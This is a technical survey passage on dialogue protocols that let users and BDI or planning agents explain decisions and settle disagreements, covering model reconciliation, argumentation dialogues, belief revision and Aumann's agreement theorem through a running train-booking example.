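A user who objects to an agent's decision often doesn't know which premise to challenge. Someone puzzled by the 06:10 booking might dispute the punctuality figures before learning that the agent had followed a rule they had never heard of. Dennis and Oren (2021), in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, designed a dialogue protocol that traces such a disagreement to its source. Their longer article of the same title (Dennis and Oren, 2022) includes fuller proofs and a strategy for choosing questions.

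### Beliefs, plans and percepts

The protocol is for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which programmers build from explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Dennis and Oren use a simplified kind of agent that stores its goals among its beliefs, which are statements it treats as true. Each plan has a priority, a list of conditions, any changes to make to the beliefs and, usually, an action. Percepts are reports from outside, such as sensor readings, that add or remove beliefs.

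In each cycle, the agent takes in new percepts, selects the highest-priority plan whose conditions all match its beliefs, and carries out that plan. If no plan fits, it does nothing. A trace is a log of these steps and their times.

A train agent of this kind might have the plan "if the user likes to arrive early and the 07:40 is often late, book the 06:10". A second, lower-priority plan might be "if the user has a meeting, book the cheapest train that gets there in time". The agent follows the second plan only when a condition of the first one fails.

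Each party has their own version of the trace, which records what they think the agent perceived, believed and did. Suppose the user's version wrongly has the agent booking the 07:40. The user must be wrong about a plan, a priority or a percept, because together these determine what the agent does. In the dialogue, the two parties reveal their versions piece by piece until a mismatch appears.

### From action to percept

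One party starts by asking why the agent did or didn't do something at a certain time. They can then ask about the reasons behind each answer.

| Question | Answer | How the search can end |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent do this? | It had selected a certain plan | The other party denies that the agent did it |
| Why did it select that plan? | The plan's conditions matched its beliefs | The other party doesn't know the plan, or gives another plan priority |
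| Why did it believe that? | It had a percept, or an earlier plan added the belief | The answer is a percept, which comes from outside the agent |

If an earlier plan added the belief, the next questions are about that plan. In the train example, the questions might go from the booking to the plan behind it, then to the belief that the 07:40 is often late, and finally to the railway's data.

Either party may have to explain. When a user asks why the agent did not book the 07:40, the agent can reply by asking why the user expected it to. The user then has to say what plan they had in mind and defend it.

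Each party keeps a record of what the other has asserted and denied, much like Hamblin's commitment stores, and compares it with their own trace. Questions add nothing to these records. A party who claims that the agent held a belief must give the whole period during which it held that belief, so that the other party can point to the moment when the agent stopped holding it.

Dennis and Oren's main example is a rover that has to drive to a waypoint, then to a second location, and drill there for a sample. It stops at the waypoint. The human asks why it did not make the second move at time 17, and the robot asks why it should have. The human answers that at time 16 it should have selected the plan for moving on, which has three conditions. The robot agrees that it met the first two, because it had been at the waypoint since time 14 and had had the goal of moving on since time 11. The third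 condition is safe terrain, and the human believes the terrain had been safe since time 6. The robot replies that it was not safe from time 15. When the human asks why, the robot answers that it perceived this at time 15, and the dialogue ends after twelve messages.

In the second example, a robot inspects a site such as a nuclear waste store. When both the walls and the barrels are due for inspection, it inspects the barrels. The human asks why it didn't inspect the walls, and the robot asks why it should have. The human names the wall-inspection plan, the robot names the barrel-inspection plan, and the human replies that the wall plan has priority. In the 2021 version the robot ranks barrels above walls, and in the 2022 version it ranks them equally. In either version, both know the same plans and agree that both plans were applicable, so questions about beliefs would not have helped.

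At the end of this dialogue, only the robot knows what went wrong, because it has heard the human's ranking but the human hasn't heard the robot's. Dennis and Oren guarantee only that at least one party can identify the disagreement, and they leave it to the robot to tell the human afterward, outside the protocol.

Finding the disagreement can explain an agent's decision without showing whether the agent was right about the world. Dennis and Oren treat the agent's own trace as correct, so any mismatch counts as a mistake by the person trying to understand it. That makes sense if the person wants to know why a rover stopped. But if dust on the camera made safe ground look dangerous, a person who thought the ground was safe would be right, and the dialogue would still end with the rover's perception of danger.

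The same is true of the four early trips. The agent's percepts were accurate, because the user did arrive an hour early each time. The mistake is in the plan the agent used to form, from those four arrivals, the belief that the user likes arriving early. The user can locate the disagreement by saying that they know of no such plan, but the protocol has no move for arguing that the plan is bad.

### Why the search ends and what it finds

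Dennis and Oren prove that every dialogue ends. A question about an action at time T leads to a plan selected at T − 1. A question about that plan leads to beliefs the agent already held, and a question about a belief leads either to a percept, which ends that line of questioning, or to a plan selected earlier. The parties can exchange only a few messages about any one moment before they have to agree, stop or go further back. Since they can't go back past time 0, the dialogue must eventually end.

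They also give an upper bound on the number of messages. Let k be the number of plans, g the number of conditions a plan has, and T the number of time points. No one may repeat a move, so the parties can assert at most k plans for each time point, and each plan leads to at most g claims about beliefs. The number of messages is therefore O(gTk), meaning it grows at most in proportion to g × T × k.

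The rover has four plans with at most three conditions each, and the human asks about time 17, so gTk is 3 × 17 × 4 = 204. The actual dialogue took twelve messages. For an agent with 200 plans of five conditions each and a log of 10,000 steps, gTk is ten million. A computer could handle that many questions, but a person would need a way to skip most of them.

The most important result is that if the parties disagree about what the agent did, some dialogue will find the root cause. If one party thinks the agent booked the 06:10 and the other thinks it booked the 07:40, they must have different plans in mind, because a single plan can't produce both actions. One party may not know the other's plan, or they may rank the two plans differently. Otherwise, they must disagree about whether some condition held. A belief about that condition came from either a percept or an earlier plan. If it came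 from a percept, they have found the cause. If it came from a plan, the same argument applies at an earlier time, and the repetition must end because the trace has a beginning.

The 2022 version contains an exception, because it lets plans have equal priority and has the agent choose between them at random. Suppose both parties rank walls and barrels equally, but the human expected walls and the robot happened to pick barrels. They differ only on the outcome of a random choice, but the rules let the human claim that walls have priority, and the robot then records that the human ranks walls higher. The dialogue ends in an apparent disagreement about priorities, even though both parties rank the two plans equally.

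### Looking for disagreement or confirming agreement

The theorem guarantees that some dialogue finds the cause, but a party that asks the wrong questions can spend a long time on matters that nobody disputes. In Dennis and Oren's strategy, a party asks "why" only about claims that conflict with its own trace, and does so whenever possible. The robot in the rover example does this when it accepts that it was at the waypoint and questions only the claim about the terrain. Dennis and Oren prove that a party following the strategy always has a legal reply.

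Someone who wants to confirm that there is *no* disagreement has to ask "why" wherever the rules allow and accept a claim only when no other move is left. Identical traces will never produce a difference in dialogue, but a short dialogue without a difference doesn't prove that the traces are identical, and a complete check could take a very long time. Dennis and Oren leave ways of shortening this check to later work.

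The choice of strategy matters when two parties want the same thing for different reasons. Suppose the travel office also prefers the 06:10 train, but only because it thinks the ticket is cheaper. A search for disagreement would never begin, because it requires the parties to disagree about the action. A confirmatory dialogue would reveal that the office has the price wrong, an error that will matter for the next booking.

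### Limits of the protocol

The protocol requires both parties to reason flawlessly from their own version of the agent's program, but people don't. A user might know the rule about early trains and know that the 07:40 is often late, yet still expect the 07:40 because they never combined the two. The user's beliefs and plans match the agent's, so the protocol finds no difference. Dennis and Oren say the protocol would need extending to suit people who forget a belief or fail to apply a rule.

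One run may also reveal only one disagreement. A user who is wrong about both the punctuality figures and the priorities may have to correct one mistake, then start again to find the other. Dennis and Oren assume that the parties update their beliefs between runs, but leave open how. Letting them change their minds during a dialogue would require moves for taking back a claim, which Hamblin's games already had.

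There is little evidence that the protocol helps anyone, because Dennis and Oren did not test it with users. Two programs produced the published dialogues, one of them playing the human. Dennis and Oren chose dialogues that made intuitive sense from a large number of examples, and report that the basic rules can produce many digressions that look pointless to people.

### Asking what the other party understood

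Dennis and Oren's parties always understand each other's messages, because each message names a plan, belief or percept exactly. In ordinary conversation people leave premises and conclusions unstated, and a listener may fill them in wrongly. Castagna, Mosca and colleagues (2020), in *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, include a set of moves for this problem by Andreas Xydis of King's College London. It has three main questions:

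- "Why?" asks for missing support, and the speaker answers with premises.
- "And so?" asks what the speaker was getting at, and the speaker answers with the intended conclusion.
- "What did you understand?" asks the listener to spell out the argument they took the speaker to be making. The speaker then confirms that reading or says what they meant.

Xydis illustrates them with an invented interrogation inspired by *Frazier v. Cupp*, a 1969 American criminal case. Frazier tells a police officer that he was at his cousin's block of flats the whole time and that his cousin can confirm it. The officer replies, "Your cousin confessed." The officer means that the cousin admitted she was asleep and so can't confirm anything. Frazier assumes she told the police that he had left her flat for a few minutes. He answers that he was on the phone in the corridor, which is part of the building.

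The officer can't see what the corridor has to do with it and asks "And so?" Frazier has nothing to add and repeats his argument. The officer then asks what Frazier understood, hears about the supposed few minutes' absence, and explains what the remark meant. Asking for more support would not have uncovered the misunderstanding, because Frazier's argument was already complete but answered a point the officer had never made.

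A user and an agent could misunderstand each other in the same way. Suppose the user objects to the 06:10 train by saying, "The meeting is at the airport office", meaning it is right next to the station. The agent takes this to mean that the office is far away, and replies that the early train leaves plenty of time for a taxi. If the user asks what the agent understood, one answer from the agent clears up the confusion.

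Under Xydis's rules, a party can ask this question only after an "And so?" has failed to help, so somebody must first notice that a reply doesn't fit. A misunderstanding that leads to a sensible-looking reply would go undetected. Xydis also conjectures that if both parties reason perfectly, the dialogue accepts the same arguments as a Dung graph in which everything is spelled out.

### How people explain things to each other

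These protocols come from logic and invented examples. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, instead started from transcripts. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, question sessions on the website Reddit, US Supreme Court hearings and conversations with chatbots. In 313 of them people talked to each other, and in 85 a person talked to a chatbot. The researchers labeled each piece of a dialogue, for example as a "why" question or a counterargument, and built a model from the patterns. (The word "grounded" in their title refers to this method and has nothing to do with grounding in conversation.)

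In their model, a dialogue begins with a question, an explanation or an argument. The explainer may ask for clarification before answering. The listener can then acknowledge the explanation, ask a follow-up question or dispute it. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation, and the explanation can resume when the argument ends. One explanation can contain several arguments. Arguments occurred regularly in conversations between people, except in the Reddit sessions, but were almost absent from conversations with chatbots. Chatbots in 2019 were much weaker than today's, so people may argue more with current ones.

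Most types of dialogue ended with an explanation more often than with anything else, though the listener may have shown understanding earlier. Walton's earlier model includes an examination stage, in which the explainer tests whether the listener has understood. Madumal and colleagues found no such stage in their transcripts, only acknowledgments, which are weak evidence of understanding. They also left commitments out of their model because they could not observe them in the transcripts. An agent that followed their model would therefore need another way to record what its user had accepted.

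They tested the model with 14 people playing a computer version of *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes. An agent tracked the opponent's eye movements, predicted the opponent's next routes and explained its predictions in a chat window. A hidden researcher wrote the agent's messages, following the model's rules. In one exchange, the agent predicted a route from Pittsburgh to Houston. The player disagreed and said the opponent was heading for El Paso. The agent accepted this and added that the opponent was now looking there.

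Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the model. The other five failed because moves overlapped, for example when a player began an argument before the previous exchange had finished. This shows that people can talk comfortably within the model's rules, but the test was fairly easy. The researcher kept to the rules, so half of each conversation was almost certain to fit, and the model allows most of what people normally do after hearing an explanation. Madumal and colleagues did not measure whether the players understood the predictions any better.

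### Shorter routes to the difference

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), Michael Winikoff tries to spare users the long chain of questions by having the agent answer "Why X rather than Y?" The agent works out all the reasons for X, then removes those that support Y equally well, such as the ten o'clock meeting in the choice between the two trains.

Winikoff tested such answers on people. According to Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan*, the contrastive explanations were significantly shorter. People preferred them in some scenarios, and the explanations could increase people's trust, their confidence that the system was correct, and their sense that they understood it. Full explanations sometimes left people less confident than no explanation. This is good evidence against telling users everything, but it concerns how people felt about the system, and people can feel sure they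 understood a decision and still be wrong about it.

Davies and Esfandiari's own method, Ex-Plan, searches the agent's log for the event that ruled out the alternative. It takes four steps:

1. Find the plan that produced the action.
2. Find a plan that would have produced the alternative. If there are several, choose the one whose conditions are most like those of the first plan.
3. List the conditions that only the second plan requires.
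4. For each of them, find the last event that made it false before the agent chose.

In their example, a household robot orders beer online when its owner expected it to fetch one from the fridge. To fetch one, the robot must believe there is beer in the fridge, and Ex-Plan returns the moment when the robot lost that belief. For the rover, the same search should lead to the percept at time 15 after a single question. Davies and Esfandiari point out that users of Dennis and Oren's protocol may have to ask many questions before reaching the decisive fact.

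The shortcut is limited when both plans were applicable, as with the walls and the barrels, because no missing condition explains the choice. Ex-Plan can then answer only if the log also records why the agent preferred one plan. It also has no model of what the user believes, and it searches for the alternative only among the agent's own plans. Dennis and Oren's protocol requires users to state the plan they had in mind, which can reveal that they were counting on one the agent doesn't have. Davies and Esfandiari tested Ex-Plan on three small programs, without users.

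In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues compute explanations from what an agent did at each moment, so the explanations stay accurate when the agent repeats an action or uses the same plan several times. They also define two message types, AskWhy and TellWhy, that let one agent ask another for its reasons. In their example, a cleaning robot picks up a piece of garbage, and even an excerpt from the explanation lists eight factors, including five goals. With explanations this long, users might want to hear only where their view differs from the robot's. The system is a prototype, and the researchers translated the robot's log by hand for this example.

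All of these methods need an agent whose plans and beliefs people can read. Winikoff and colleagues warn that generating plans with a language model may make behavior harder to trace, because such plans lack a stable logical structure. They intend to connect their explainer to ChatBDI, which uses a language model to translate between ordinary language and the messages of BDI agents. Users could then ask "Why not the 07:40?" in their own words and get an answer computed from the log, provided the language model translated both the question and the answer correctly.

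## Deciding who should change their view

Once a user and an agent have found the premise they disagree about, they still have to decide which of them should change their view. Dennis and Oren's protocol cannot help with this, because it treats the agent's log as correct. Other systems differ in whether the agent corrects the user or the user corrects the agent.

### Model reconciliation

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that an agent should explain a puzzling decision by changing the parts of the human's model that make the decision look wrong. They call this model reconciliation. Their agents are robots that plan, meaning they find the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A model contains the starting situation, the goal, and the cost, preconditions and effects of each action.

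Let Mᴿ be the robot's model and Mᴴ the human's. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan π* is the best one by its own lights, so C(π*, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ), but the human's model contains a cheaper plan or doesn't allow π* at all. A complete explanation is a set of changes that turns Mᴴ into a new model M′ in which

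C(π*, M′) = C*(M′).

Each change must bring the human's model closer to the robot's, so the robot can't use a falsehood to make its plan look good. The robot searches for the smallest set of changes that works.

One example is the Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To move a block, it picks the block up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A human who thinks the robot can drive without tucking its arm sees no reason for that step. The smallest explanation is the single fact that driving requires a tucked arm.

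That explanation can stop working later. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, but the human doesn't know this. If they learn from someone else that driving requires a lowered torso, they will expect a separate crouching step and find the plan wrong again. A longer explanation that gives both facts about the torso avoids this problem. Nothing else the human learns about the robot's model can then make the plan look wrong.

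A complete explanation can leave out most of the differences between a robot's model and a human's. Chakraborti and colleagues created the human's model by deleting ten facts from the robot's, and the smallest complete explanation restored only two or three of them in a block-stacking task and one or two in a rover task. Finding the smallest explanation can be slow. For one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three facts and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

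The same method applies to the 06:10 train. Suppose an early start is as bad for the user as losing 30 minutes, and missing the start of the meeting is as bad as losing 120. The user thinks the 07:40 is late one morning in twenty. The agent thinks it is late one morning in three, and that the user doesn't mind getting up early. Changing either belief in the user's model to match the agent's makes the 06:10 the better choice.

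| Change to the user's model | Expected loss with the 06:10 | Expected loss with the 07:40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 6 |
| "The 07:40 is late one morning in three" | 30 | 40 |
| "You don't mind getting up early" | 0 | 6 |

Both explanations change one belief, so the method ranks them equally. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there can be more than one smallest explanation, and that users value formally equivalent ones differently. Here the difference is large. The user can check the first claim against the railway's records and may well change their mind. The second claim is about what the user likes, so if they disagree, the agent should change its view.

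### Two assumptions

The original version of model reconciliation assumes the agent already knows the human's model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would have to learn it in practice, but they set that problem aside to focus on the explanations. A related paper, *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), says the observer's model is unknown in most cases. An agent that guesses this model wrong may explain something the user already knew and leave out the fact they were missing.

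It also assumes that one explanation is enough, with the exchange ending once the human adopts the changes the agent delivers. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the human could instead negotiate, for example to change the robot's model, but they don't develop the idea. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later textbook, still defines an explanation as an update to the human's model.

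An agent can also keep the human's model as it is and choose a plan that already makes sense to the human. These researchers call this an explicable plan. The agent would then book the 07:40 without comment. The user gets the train they expected, but if the agent is right about the delays, it has chosen a worse plan to avoid discussing them.

### DR-Arg

Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *DR-HAI*, drop both assumptions. In their system, which they later renamed DR-Arg, neither party can see the other's beliefs and the user can object as often as they have something new to say. An explainer, normally the agent, and an explainee, normally the user, take turns and choose from four moves:

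- **Query** asks for an argument for a claim. Only the user can make this move, and after the first query only about premises the agent has used.
- **Support** answers a query with an argument. Only the agent can make it.
- **Refute** gives a counterargument. Either party can make it, and may borrow premises the other has stated.
- **Understand** ends a party's turn when no other move is available. The 2023 version called it "agree-to-disagree".

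Both parties' arguments go into commitment stores of the kind Hamblin introduced. Vasileiou and colleagues illustrate the rules with a nine-move dialogue written entirely in letters. The last column of the table gives a possible meaning for each move.

| Move | Speaker and type | Premises | With the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User queries c | | "Why is the 06:10 the right train?" |
| 2 | Agent supports c | a, b, a ∧ b → c | "You have a meeting at ten, and the 07:40 is often late" |
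| 3 | User refutes c | e, e → ¬c | "I'd be short of sleep, so it's the wrong train" |
| 4 | Agent refutes e | d, d → ¬e | "You'll fall asleep early tonight, so you won't be" |
| 5 | User queries d | | "Why do you think I'll fall asleep early?" |
| 6 | Agent supports d | f, f → d | "Your lights will be off by nine" |
| 7 | User refutes f | g, a, g ∧ a → ¬f | "I work late before a meeting, and you just said I have one" |
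| 8 | Agent understands | | |
| 9 | User understands | | |

In move 7 the user turns one of the agent's own premises, the meeting, against it. The agent has no answer and the dialogue ends there. (The published rules seem to allow one more reply. From the user's own rule and its belief about the lights, the agent could conclude that the user won't work late tonight. But that would only assume the disputed premise again.)

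### What the theorems guarantee

Vasileiou and colleagues prove two theorems about these dialogues, the first of which is that every dialogue ends. Both parties have finitely many beliefs, so they can build only finitely many arguments, and they may not repeat one. They also always have a move, because "understand" is available whenever the other moves are not.

The second theorem is that every dialogue that ends is successful, meaning that the user's updated beliefs imply every claim the user asked about. In the example, those claims are c (the 06:10 is the right train) and d (the user will fall asleep early).

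This is surprising, since the user had the last word. It follows from how the update works. Let E be the user's beliefs and P the premises of one of the agent's arguments. The updated beliefs are

E′ = (E ∪ P) \ M,

where M is a smallest set of the user's *old* beliefs whose removal makes the rest consistent. The agent's premises always go in, and any conflict costs the user a belief. The agent had an argument for c and an argument for d, so adding their premises is bound to make the user's beliefs imply both. The proof doesn't depend on what the user said in reply. It would work equally well if the agent had been wrong about everything, as long as its beliefs didn't contradict one another.

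In Vasileiou and colleagues' example, the update removes two of the user's beliefs. One is e, that an early start would leave them short of sleep. The other is g ∧ a → ¬f, the rule behind the objection the agent never answered. The user still believes that they work late before meetings, but now also believes that their lights will be off by nine.

Vasileiou and colleagues say that they aim for understanding, and that the user may still disagree with the decision afterward. The theorem is more reasonable when read this way. In the 2023 version, the user's set of beliefs represents what the user thinks the *agent* believes, so the agent's word should normally settle the matter, because an agent that says it expects the lights to be off by nine presumably does expect it. The user has learned how the agent reasons and can still think it is mistaken. But on this reading, the theorem gives neither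 party a reason to change their view of the trains.

The two readings are easy to confuse, because Vasileiou and colleagues measure understanding by how similar the two sets of beliefs are. Their score is the average of two overlaps, one between the statements each set contains and one between the simple facts each implies. The overlap between sets X and Y is 2|X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|). After the full update, the user has nine statements and the agent seven, with seven in common. The user's statements imply seven simple facts and the agent's six, with six in common. The score is

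½ × 14/16 + ½ × 12/13 ≈ 0.90.

A single explanation of c, without any dialogue, scores 0.50. If the sets record what each party believes about the world, a critic who can recite the agent's whole argument but accepts none of it could score zero, because the score would then measure agreement rather than understanding.

Vasileiou and colleagues also run the same example through an older protocol for persuasion. The agent asserts c, the user asserts the opposite, and after some back and forth the agent fails to persuade the user. Under the other protocol the dialogue succeeds, even though the agent and the user each start with the same beliefs in both cases. The outcomes differ because only the persuasion protocol lets the user's objections count against the agent.

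### The study of a disconnected robot

Vasileiou and colleagues tested their approach on 97 people recruited online. Each participant read about Roomie, a new cleaning robot that won't connect to the internet. The phone app shows "connected", the cable is secure, and a flashing light beside the internet port suggests the port is in use. All participants then saw Roomie being asked why it was disconnected. In one group, 49 participants received a single explanation, which a program computed on the assumption that they knew only what the introduction had told them. The other 48 could follow up by choosing from four prepared questions and stop whenever they liked.

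| | Single explanation | Dialogue | Dialogue, more than one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 49 | 48 | 37 |
| Comprehension (out of 4) | 0.30 | 2.60 | 2.94 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.94 | 3.56 | 3.73 |

The differences between the two main groups were statistically significant. The last column is weaker evidence because its 37 members chose to ask more questions, and they may have been more curious or more careful to begin with. The other 11 people in the dialogue group averaged about 1.5 on comprehension, possibly because they asked less or because they cared less.

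The single-explanation group's score of 0.30 is more puzzling because it is worse than chance. The comprehension test had four questions with four options each, so random guessing would earn 1.0 on average. The group gave about 15 correct answers out of 196, and guessing would have produced about 49. The introduction probably led participants to wrong answers, because it matches several of them. For example, one question asked why the light was flashing. The correct answer was that the battery was low, but the wrong answer "Internet port was in use" matched the introduction.

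The single explanation therefore seems to have left out most of what the test covered, such as the expired license and the outdated app, while people in the dialogue group could get this information by asking. Vasileiou and colleagues suggest that the first group scored low because they couldn't ask follow-up questions and received only what Roomie assumed they needed. This is an advantage of dialogue when an agent has misjudged its user. But the study had no third group that received the same facts in one message, so it doesn't show that dialogue works better than such a message.

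Roomie was also right every time. Participants could raise objections from the prepared list, but each objection rested on a mistake that Roomie then corrected. The study shows how people learn from an agent that knows more than they do, but it didn't test cases where the user knows more.

### Letting the user correct the agent

*Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) presents a dialogue in which the agent is the one that changes its view. The agent recommends activities such as exercise, and a disagreement starts when the user rejects a recommendation. The agent's explanations are meant to help the user find the fault in its reasoning, not to convince the user.

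The agent uses default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980 for reasoning with assumptions that normally hold but have exceptions. It treats some facts as certain, such as "the user wants only one workout a day". It also has default rules of the form "if A is true and nothing known contradicts B, assume B". One rule might be to suggest a run when it isn't raining, and another to suggest the rowing machine on any day. On a dry day, the agent can't follow both rules because the user wants only one workout, so it works out each possible outcome and picks the one that ranks highest in an order of preference.

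Wolff and colleagues start with the example of a user who is told to go running and answers, "I don't want to go running because it is raining." This could mean that the agent hasn't noticed the rain, that the user would rather not run in the rain if there is an alternative, or that the user won't run in the rain at all. Each meaning calls for a different repair, and choosing the wrong one causes trouble later.

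| What is wrong | Repair | What can happen after a different repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hasn't noticed the rain | Correct the fact | Ranking yoga above running would stop runs on dry days too |
| The user prefers another workout when it rains | Change the ranking | A ban on running would leave no workout on wet days when nothing else is possible |
| The user will never run in the rain | Add a rule against it | A lower ranking would still send the user out when nothing else is possible |

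The dialogue finds the error in stages. The agent first gives a short explanation that names the goal, the action and the relevant circumstances, such as "To get your workout, go for a run, since it isn't raining." The user then picks out the part that is wrong. If that is "it isn't raining", the agent checks whether this is among its certain facts or follows from them. If so, it shows the smallest set of facts that implies it, and the user deletes any that are false. The rule for running then no longer applies, and the agent can suggest the rowing machine.

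If the agent already knows about the rain, the user will pick out the run itself. The run was only an assumption, so the agent asks what it should suggest instead. Suppose the user says yoga. What the agent does next depends on why it didn't suggest yoga in the first place:

1. If yoga was a possible outcome that lost to running, the agent shows the preference that decided it, and the user can change the ranking.
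2. If the agent has no rule that leads to yoga, it asks when yoga is suitable and how it compares with the other options, then adds a rule.
3. If something the agent believes rules yoga out, it shows the beliefs responsible, and the user again picks out the wrong one.
4. If it has a rule for yoga whose conditions don't hold, it names the missing condition. The user can add that condition as a fact or ask why the agent doesn't believe it.

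The order of these steps may cause a problem for the user who will *never* run in the rain. The dialogue lets them answer "anything except running", but the agent first looks for a possible outcome without a run. On most days it will find one, such as the rowing machine, and then offer to change the ranking. This turns the user's ban into a preference, so if the rowing machine breaks, the agent could recommend a run in the rain.

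Wolff and colleagues have not tested the dialogue with users, and they leave two questions for later work. The first is how to separate lasting changes from exceptions. A user with a cold may want to skip today's run without changing future recommendations. The second is which parts of the agent's knowledge users should not be able to change, because some changes could stop the agent from working properly or make it unsafe. The second question also applies to the train agent. Its knowledge may include the fact that the travel office must approve every purchase, and deleting that fact would not give the user permission to buy tickets.

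The dialogue also has no step in which the agent can defend a fact. A user who wrongly believes that the 07:40 is always punctual can delete the delays from the agent's knowledge as easily as a user who is right. When there is a conflict, the user's corrections always replace what the agent believed, whereas DR-Arg always keeps the agent's premises.

### Corrections to an assistive robot

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that combines the two directions, built for people with severe motor impairments. The user steers the arm, and the robot offers to complete actions such as grasping a cup. If the robot doesn't offer an action the user expected, the user can ask why. A language model then compares the question with the robot's records and looks for one of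 five kinds of difference between the user's beliefs and the robot's.

| Divergence | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't know this kind of object | Grasping a toy pineapple | It has no such object in its database |
| It knows the object but hasn't detected it here | Grasping a purple mug | It sees no purple mug |
| It has never learned the action | Cutting an apple | It has no training for cutting |
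| It knows the action but a condition is missing | Pouring from a thermos | It believes that it isn't holding the thermos |
| There is no real divergence | Grasping an apple within reach | It can do this already |

The user can accept the explanation or contradict it. If the robot says that something is impossible because the microwave is closed, the user can reply, "But the microwave is open!" and the robot overwrites its record. If the robot hasn't detected an object, it first looks for more evidence. The language model, which can also process images, searches the camera image and, if it finds the object, suggests how to move the wheelchair for a better view. If this fails, the robot takes the user's word that the object is there, adds it to its records, and asks the user to steer the arm toward it.

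This division of authority makes sense in a kitchen, since the user can see whether the microwave is open and the robot's perception can be wrong. But teaching the robot a new object or action often requires an expert, so Besch and colleagues let users correct only its beliefs about the current scene.

They tested the method on 40 simulated situations, running each three times. The explanations were correct in 100% of cases when the robot had failed to detect an object and in 79% when a condition was missing. The robot's suggestions for recovering from a failed detection were correct in 78% of cases. The same small open model did considerably worse when it was given only the camera image, without the robot's records. Some mistakes came from names in those records, such as "ikea_bagganas", the product name of a kitchen cabinet, which the model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a dictionary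 of such names raised the accuracy of explanations for missing conditions from 79% to 92%.

The samples are small, and the last two figures come from only 11 situations. One of the researchers and the language model that had produced the answers graded them, although their verdicts agreed closely. The researchers gave the real robot its commands themselves, so there is no evidence yet that its intended users would find the explanations clear or the corrections easy to make.

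### Belief revision

Philosophers and computer scientists study how to fit new information into existing beliefs under the name of belief revision. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory in 1985, and their conditions for rational revision are known as the AGM postulates after their initials. Let K be everything a person believes, including whatever follows from it, and let K ∗ φ be what they believe after revising by a new statement φ. The success postulate is

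φ ∈ K ∗ φ,

which means that the new statement always gets in. Another postulate requires the result to be consistent unless φ contradicts itself. If φ conflicts with K, some old belief therefore has to go. The postulates don't determine which one, and a common way to choose is to rank beliefs by how firmly the person holds them.

DR-Arg's update obeys the success postulate for everything the agent says, and the dialogue by Wolff and colleagues nearly always obeys it for what the user says. The postulate makes sense when somebody has already decided that a statement is true and only needs to adjust their other beliefs to fit. It suits challenges badly, because someone who is challenged still has to decide what is true. An agent that followed it would believe that the 07:40 is never late as soon as the user said so, then believe the opposite when a timetable site contradicted the user, whether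 or not either gave evidence. If the user said that the 07:40 is punctual, the agent said that it isn't, and both followed the postulate at once, they would swap views and still disagree.

Non-prioritized revision drops the success postulate, so new information doesn't automatically override old beliefs. In 1997, Makinson proposed a version called screened revision, which protects a core of beliefs and accepts φ only if φ is consistent with that core. Otherwise K stays the same. This is one answer to the question Wolff and colleagues leave open, because a designer could put the rule that the travel office must approve in the core and leave the user's tastes outside it.

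Credibility-limited revision, which Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues introduced in 2001, works with a set C of statements that are credible enough to accept:

K ∘ φ = K ∗ φ if φ is in C, and K ∘ φ = K otherwise.

Selective revision, which Eduardo Fermé and Hansson proposed in 1999, lets an agent accept only part of a new claim. Given a claim φ, the agent revises its beliefs by f(φ), usually a weaker claim that follows from φ. If a user says that the 07:40 is never late, for example, the agent could accept only that it was on time whenever the user took it.

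In 2002, Marcelo Falappa, Gabriele Kern-Isberner and Guillermo Simari proposed a form of belief revision that is closer to dialogue. Someone who hears a claim that conflicts with their beliefs asks for an explanation before accepting it. They then weigh the claim and its supporting reasons against their existing beliefs, and may give up some of either. This fits how people handle challenges much better than the success postulate does.

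None of these methods determines what belongs in the core or in C, and a bad choice can be worse than accepting everything. An agent with "the user likes to arrive early" in its core would reject every correction of that belief. A better arrangement would depend on the subject, as the burden of proof does. The agent would normally defer to the user about what the user likes, but not about when the trains run.

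One remark can contain claims about different subjects. "I was only early because there was no later train" makes a claim about why the user arrived early and another about the timetable. Using selective revision, the agent could accept the first provisionally and look up the second. If the timetable shows a later train on those days, the agent should tell the user before returning to its old belief, because the train may have been sold out.

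## When repeated exchange leads to agreement

Suppose the user thinks the 07:40 has a 5% chance of being late tomorrow, and the agent thinks it has a 33% chance. The user draws on years of commuting and the agent on a large set of records, so neither can easily show the other all the evidence for their estimate. They can still tell each other their estimates, revise them and repeat. Under certain conditions, two parties who do this must eventually agree, and there are limits on how long it can take.

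### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved the first of these results. It concerns priors, which are the probabilities people start with, and posteriors, which are their probabilities after seeing evidence. Applied to the train, it has four premises:

1. The user and the agent have the same prior. If they had seen exactly the same evidence, they would give the same probability that the 07:40 will be late.
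2. Both revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking account of evidence.
3. Both are honest about their probabilities.
4. Their posteriors are common knowledge, so each knows the other's, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

If all four conditions hold, the two posteriors are equal, even if the user and the agent have seen completely different evidence and never share it. Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who explain that a person's opinion sums up what they know so well that learning it removes any disagreement caused by having different information.

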